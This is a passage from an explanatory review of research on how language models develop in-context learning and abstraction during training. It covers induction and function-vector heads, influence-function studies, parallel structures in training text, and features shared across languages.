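Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency also explains the last result, because copying a label from the prompt is a general method that works for any character. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that weight decay preserved in-context learning when they applied it only to the feed-forward layers or only to the part of the network that processes images, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. Other research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a network memorises.

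Singh and colleagues suggest that nobody had reported in-context learning fading in large language models because ordinary language may prevent it, since it contains many different words, some much more common than others. They did not train large language models themselves. In-context learning still faded when they replaced the images in their task with word vectors from LLaMA, but the task was otherwise the same.

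### Strategies that compete and cooperate

Several of the same researchers examined a two-layer version of these networks in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Each prompt had two labelled images followed by a third. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. The researchers then swapped the labels:

    X → 25
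    Y → 24
    X →

A network that uses the examples should answer 25, and one that relies on memory should answer 24. The network answered 25 early in training and 24 later. But it was hardly better than chance at labelling X when the prompt did not contain the label 24. Its final strategy was therefore a hybrid, in which it searched the prompt for the label it associated with X.

This hybrid is much closer to the ensemble account than in-context copying is. It consists of narrow rules such as "if 24 appeared earlier and the current item is X, raise the score of 24", like those Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. The network's second layer had only eight heads to cover 12,800 characters, so each head probably stored many rules.

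The two strategies use the same second layer, whose heads look for a relevant label and copy it. Early in training, the first layer marks each label with the image before it, which makes the second layer's heads induction heads. Later, the first layer attends to the label itself, and the second layer matches the label to the character that usually goes with it. When the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, the networks still changed strategy in the same way. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the strategy stopped changing.

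The narrow strategy even helped the general one appear. Networks trained only on prompts that required in-context learning progressed very slowly. They learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had already switched to the hybrid strategy. But in-context learning never appeared in networks that had fully learned the hybrid strategy first.

The researchers reproduced this behaviour with a simple mathematical model. Simplified further, its loss is

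loss = (A + μ) × B + αC

Here A is the error of in-context learning, B is the error of the hybrid strategy, and C is large only when both strategies occupy the first layer. The constant α sets how strongly they compete. If in-context learning develops first and A falls to zero, the loss becomes μB + αC. Training can still lower this loss by reducing B, and the competition term eventually causes the network to lose in-context learning. If μ is zero, reducing B no longer lowers the loss once in-context learning is perfect.

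In the real network, in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different images of the same character. When the researchers removed this disadvantage by including the exact image to be labelled among the examples, in-context learning persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. Words in text often repeat exactly, which may help literal copying survive in language models. In few-shot prompts, however, the new case is rarely identical to one of the examples.

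### Simple statistics in language models

Language models learn some simple regularities first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia checkpoints on two kinds of artificial text. They drew each token in the first kind according to how common it was in the training data, and each token in the second according to how often it followed the previous token in that data.

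The models' loss on this text fell early in training, then rose, and finally fell below its earlier minimum. A model that had learned only these simple statistics would predict the text well, but as it learned more complex patterns, it would begin to predict grammar and meaning that the text lacked. Belrose and colleagues attribute the final improvement to in-context learning, which lets the model adapt to the unusual text.

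This fits the claim that simple solutions come first, but a table of common word pairs is not a memory of particular passages. The final improvement also suggests that the model could still use simple statistics. It might have retrieved them from its weights or estimated them again from the prompt, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

### From induction heads to function vectors

Induction heads follow a general rule but form early in training, which is a problem for the claim that narrow solutions come first. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads in Pythia models appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Olsson and colleagues linked the heads' sudden formation to a bump in the training loss and a rapid improvement in in-context learning.

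The timing of other attention patterns is a separate question, although *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes group the formation of these heads with that of attention sinks. In an attention sink, heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever the text contains.

The heads that carry function vectors developed later than the induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each and found that these heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise about when the induction heads formed, then kept improving gradually.

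Many of the function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early and then declined as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. By the end of training, the two groups were mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models they studied, the top 2% of heads for each role did not overlap, and in the rest they overlapped by 5% to 15%.

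One explanation is that induction is a stepping stone that some heads abandon once they develop a better method. Another is that these heads perform several functions at once, so their induction scores fall as they attend to more kinds of information. The ablation results count against the second explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head.

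Each type's importance also depended on model size and on the measure. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either type had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. As models grew, function-vector heads became more important for few-shot accuracy. However, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed in-context learning more than removing function-vector heads did, as measured by Olsson and colleagues' loss-based score. Induction heads therefore remain useful in trained models, even though they contribute little to few-shot accuracy.

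Yin and Steinhardt speculate that function-vector heads perform more abstract computations than induction heads. Function-vector heads are more useful for few-shot tasks, but Opiełka and colleagues found that these heads' signals depend heavily on the prompt's format. An induction head's rule is simpler and, in that respect, more general. So mechanisms that develop later in training are not always more abstract.

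### Following tasks through training

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested Pythia checkpoints on patterns made of random tokens. One of their tasks was to pick out the token at a particular position, as in this invented example:

    lamp river seven → river
    cloud door paint → door
    grape fork tall →

The models could follow such patterns, although they are very unlikely to have memorised them. But they did worse when the patterns contained rarer tokens, which should not affect a procedure that treats every token alike. This gap tended to level off during training. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising but is not an independent symbolic algorithm. The procedure may instead be general but work poorly with rare tokens, because the models have learned less precise vectors for them.

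Performance improved abruptly on easy pattern tasks and gradually on more complex ones. Niu and colleagues caution that the abrupt changes might only reflect large gaps between checkpoints. They also found that the part of the residual stream used to carry the answer grew early in training, then shrank and settled. As models improved at in-context learning, they came to use the same part of the residual stream for different tasks, as the abstraction account predicts, although this is only a correlation.

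More recent work on OLMo-2, another family of open models with saved checkpoints, suggests that new abilities can be added while old ones remain. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used prompts in which either two labels appeared twice each or four labels appeared once each. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint. Later, the smaller model learned not to give a label when none had been repeated, which the larger one already did most of the time at its first checkpoint. Using the category of the new case to find its label came last, and only in the larger model:

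| Ability | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Usually withholding labels that appeared once | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Finding a label by category | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

Both models still copied the repeated label at every checkpoint after the other abilities developed. However, the tests used only 30 prompts of each type, and the larger model's accuracy at finding labels by category was 67% when this ability first appeared. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance throughout, so its results can't confirm the order in which the abilities developed.

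Circuits don't necessarily become more uniform during training. At ten checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, Li and Subramani measured the share of a circuit that recurred in at least 95% of a task's examples. That share was 44% to 67% in the first 32 billion tokens and much lower later, including 7% to 19% for addition. This looks like the opposite of narrow circuits merging into a general one. But the model solved only 2% of the addition problems before a final stage of training on selected data, so its addition circuit before that stage is weak evidence of how a model adds.

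That final stage of training made the model process one task more uniformly and another less so. On a multiple-choice task about colours, accuracy rose from 38% to 98%, and the shared part of the circuit rose from at most 15% to between 30% and 33%. On the task of completing sentences like "Tom gave a ring to" with the right name, the shared part fell to 7%.

### Replacement, reuse and coexistence

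The answer depends on the system:

| System | Earlier solution | Later solution | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks that grok | A large sub-network that fits the training examples | A much smaller, general sub-network | Replacement |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Heads that match words | More heads that use their output | Reuse |
| Small transformers with fixed labels | Copying labels from the prompt | Picking out memorised labels in the prompt | A narrower strategy took over but reused the second layer |
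| Pythia | Induction heads | Function-vector heads | Some heads changed role, but both types remained |
| OLMo-2 7B | Copying repeated labels | Finding labels by category | Coexistence |

Only the first row follows Gwern's order and ends with the general solution fully replacing the narrow one. The language-model studies do not identify a memorising sub-network that a general one later replaces, so they don't support the claim that narrow sub-networks matter only early in training. They also don't show that few-shot learning stays narrow, because some of the earliest components, such as induction heads, already follow general rules.

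Most of these studies observe what forms first without testing whether the later solution depends on it. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this directly by removing induction heads during training and measuring how that affects the development of function-vector heads. If function-vector heads formed as usual, the model would not need induction heads to develop them. If they failed to form, their development would depend on induction heads, even if removing induction heads from the finished model did little harm.

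## Do larger models draw on more abstract features of their training text?

Researchers can also find out how general a model's parts are by tracing its answers back to the training text. If the passages that help a model solve a maths problem share only words with that problem, the model may have learned something narrow, but if the same passages help with every problem that needs the same method, it may have learned the method.

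### Influence functions

The direct approach would be to delete a passage from the training text, train the model again and see how its answers change. This costs far too much for a large model, so researchers use *influence functions*, a technique from statistics. These estimate how a trained model's output would change if training had given a passage slightly more weight:

influence = −(gradient of the output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the passage)

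A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the final weights, and so how much each change to the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the text.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which it uses as its guess for every number z in its training data. If the loss is ½(θ − z)² and the data are 100 numbers with an average of 10, training sets θ to 10. For an added number, 30, the gradient of the loss is 10 − 30 = −20 and H is 1, so its influence on θ is 20. Since it is one number added to 100, the formula predicts that θ will rise by 20/100, to 10.2. Retraining would give 10.198.

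For a language model, the output is usually the log-probability of a particular answer. A score of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of the passage would make the whole answer about 11% more likely.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million training passages. These are some of the influential passages they found:

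| Answer under study | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute over clips in a lift accident | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| Completing a search algorithm with variables named A, B, C and D | Text that repeats A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |
| Joking that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister and Nickelback its official band | A post about Nickelback | A parody of Brexit news |
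| Naming the Consumer Price Index as a measure of inflation | An explanation of inflation that names the index | Economics notes that name the index |

The change from words to themes appears in the first three rows but not in the last, where both models could use a passage that stated the fact.

Grosse and colleagues also tested influence across languages. They took the ten most influential English passages for each of two answers, translated the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the influence scores. The English passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with each increase in model size.

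Even the largest model remained narrow in one way, its sensitivity to word order. The researchers invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of different ways of stating it. Sentences that gave the title before the name had a strong influence on completing the title with the name. Sentences that gave the name first had much less influence, and deleting the title from them made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. In one example, English text followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence score of 0.116 for translating English into Mandarin. Reversing the order reduced the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

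Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's early layers process the preceding words and its late layers predict the next ones, so the model has to store a fact separately for each order in which its parts can appear. If so, the model lacks a single representation of the fact that it could use in either order.

### Limits of the method

The examples in the table are not a random sample. The calculation about friends was the second most influential passage for its answer, and the search algorithm was the third most influential for another answer. Grosse and colleagues also left out passages whose influence came from a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. That filter could hide some of the word overlap in large models.

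Many of the answers came from an assistant larger than any of the four models, which also makes it harder to compare sizes. Even if a small model can't solve the clips problem, training on a passage can make the answer more likely by raising the probability the model gives the word "clips". Its influential passages might therefore show what it does when it can't solve a problem, and reveal little about how it solves others.

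The calculation itself relies on several approximations:

- It estimates the effect of small changes near the final weights. It could miss a passage that helped a circuit to form early in training, as induction heads do.
- It covers only the weights in feed-forward layers and treats attention as fixed, although few-shot learning depends heavily on attention heads.
- H is too large to compute for models of this size, so the researchers approximated it, partly by treating the layers as independent.
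- They searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some passages with more influence.

The estimates agreed well with a different calculation that also keeps the model close to its final weights. This doesn't show that the estimates would match the result of retraining.

### Documents that demonstrate a procedure

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided using models too small to do the task. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and chose types of maths problem that each model solved at least 80% of the time. Each model answered 40 maths problems and 40 factual questions, and the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

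For factual questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, though the larger model's questions were more obscure. For maths problems, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The answers did exist in lower-ranked documents, where the researchers found intermediate results for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems.

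The influential documents for maths problems often showed how to solve them. For problems about finding the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included the method, as code or an equation, for 16 of the 20 problems in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that influenced the model on one slope problem also tended to influence it on the others. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation, though some of the original correlation seemed to come from the layout of the steps.

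This is good evidence against retrieval of stored answers, but weaker evidence against narrow sub-networks, because documents that influenced one type of problem mostly didn't influence the other types in the same way. A model with one sub-network for slopes and another for linear equations would produce that pattern.

Ruis and colleagues also consider whether the models rely on rare documents that their sample missed. They think this is unlikely for simple sums, and point out that the documents they did find were clearly relevant.

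The comparison between the two model sizes is hard to interpret. Individual documents had less influence on maths answers than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer, and this difference was greater in the larger model. This suggests the larger model drew on more general material. But in the same model, the most influential documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for maths than for facts, which suggests the opposite. Ruis and colleagues say this second result might be noise.

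### Removing parallel structures

Neither of these studies used few-shot prompts. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked which features of ordinary text train a model to use examples. They proposed *parallel structures*, pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. An article might mention "Lisbon, the capital of Portugal" and, a few paragraphs later, "Athens, the capital of Greece". Predicting "Greece" is a little like completing a few-shot prompt.

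To find such pairs, Chen and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 model one training step on the earlier phrases and measured how much this helped it predict the end of a later one:

strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

They replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, then continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same number of tokens, chosen at random, replaced. They tested all the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The scores are percentage points above guessing.

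| Parameters | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 17.3 | 5.1 | 71% |
| 345 million | 34.9 | 16.7 | 52% |
| 744 million | 42.6 | 24.3 | 43% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.2 | 24.0 | 42% |

Compared with training on unaltered text, breaking parallel structures reduced the models' few-shot accuracy by 51% on average, and random replacements reduced it by about 2%. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of a task, both groups were about equally accurate, so breaking the structures mainly harmed the models' ability to use examples in a prompt.

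Chen and colleagues changed the training text, trained models on it and compared them with a control group, so they can attribute the difference in accuracy to which tokens they replaced. An influence function only estimates, from one finished model, what a small change in the training text would do, and that estimate may be wrong. To check their method, Ruis and colleagues removed the documents with the highest scores and retrained, which reduced accuracy more than removing random documents did. However, they did this only with fine-tuning data, not with the much larger body of text used in the first stage of training. Even with accurate scores, developers would not know what to train on, since, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues, the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the ones to show it next.

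One of Chen and colleagues' results supports the abstraction account. In another version of the experiment, they left exact repetitions intact and broke only the other parallel structures. Copying accuracy still fell by 82%. A narrow copying mechanism learned from repeated phrases should have still worked, so copying seems to depend partly on something the model also uses for looser patterns.

Another explanation is that the random tokens may have trained the models to rely less on earlier text in general, since they appeared exactly where earlier text would have helped with the prediction. Chen and colleagues chose this method because it makes a model unlearn an existing ability, and they lacked the resources to train new models from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would learn from examples if its training text had never contained parallel structures.

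*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics, and reports that this improves the later training. Since the abstract data has no real-world content, any benefit suggests that the models learned something reusable from its structure.

The relative damage in Chen and colleagues' experiment was smaller in the larger models, which might mean that their few-shot ability depends less on these patterns. But the two larger models were also trained with a learning rate a third as high, so they may simply have unlearned less.

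### Features shared between languages

Researchers can also look for abstraction inside models of different sizes. Using the same methods as in their work on addition, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the model used largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness in each language, and separate features to track which language to answer in.

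They tested this by replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. In all three languages, the model then gave a synonym in the language of the question. The replacement features had to be about four times as strong as normal before they took effect. The shared features also often had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in the other languages.

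To see how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs and their translations through the model and measured

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares the features a model activates when it reads the same paragraph in two languages. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either version, so if each version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features than a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model.

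This is more direct evidence of abstraction than influence scores are, but it comes from only two models. The features also belong to substitute networks that are imperfect copies of the models, so part of the difference could come from how accurate each copy is.

Studies of open models suggest that size has a smaller or less regular effect. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked at features that respond to toxic text in two Qwen3 models and found "somewhat stronger" overlap between languages in the model with 8 billion parameters than in the one with 1.7 billion. In both models, the overlap depended on which languages were compared. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features shared by 9 to 15 languages in a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, so even a small model can have such features.

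The model family can also matter a lot. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Gemma model shared about 90% of its features between languages across its layers. In two Qwen models, which behaved much alike, the shared fraction started lower and rose from layer to layer. Someone comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

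*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tests whether models can use knowledge from one language in another. Larger models did better in every model family, but the gains tended to shrink as models grew.

### From abstract influence to abstraction

An influence score depends on how much the gradients for a passage and an answer overlap, after the correction for H. If a model handled Korean and English with entirely separate weights, English passages should have almost no influence on Korean answers. The cross-language result is therefore evidence that the larger models used some of the same weights for both. It doesn't show what those weights represent, which could be the meaning of the question or something much less specific, such as the fact that the text is a conversation.

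Thematic influence is easier to explain without abstraction. A model that averages over stored passages, as nostalgebraist proposed, would also draw on many related passages, each with a small effect. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, which is evidence against simple copying but not against averaging. A larger model might just be better at finding stored passages that resemble the prompt in meaning.

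The results fit Huh and colleagues' argument that training on more tasks leaves fewer workable representations. They also fit the label experiments in which larger models learned more from their examples. But most of these comparisons cover only two to four model sizes. If a smaller model shares 20% of its features between languages and a larger one shares 40%, sharing might keep rising with size, or it might already have levelled off. It is also not safe to extend the trend to models much larger than 52 billion parameters.

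A larger model trained on the same text also usually predicts it better, so the abstraction might come from better prediction rather than size itself. Researchers could separate the two by comparing a fully trained small model with an earlier checkpoint of a large one that has the same loss. If the large model still drew on more abstract passages, size would have an effect beyond improving prediction.
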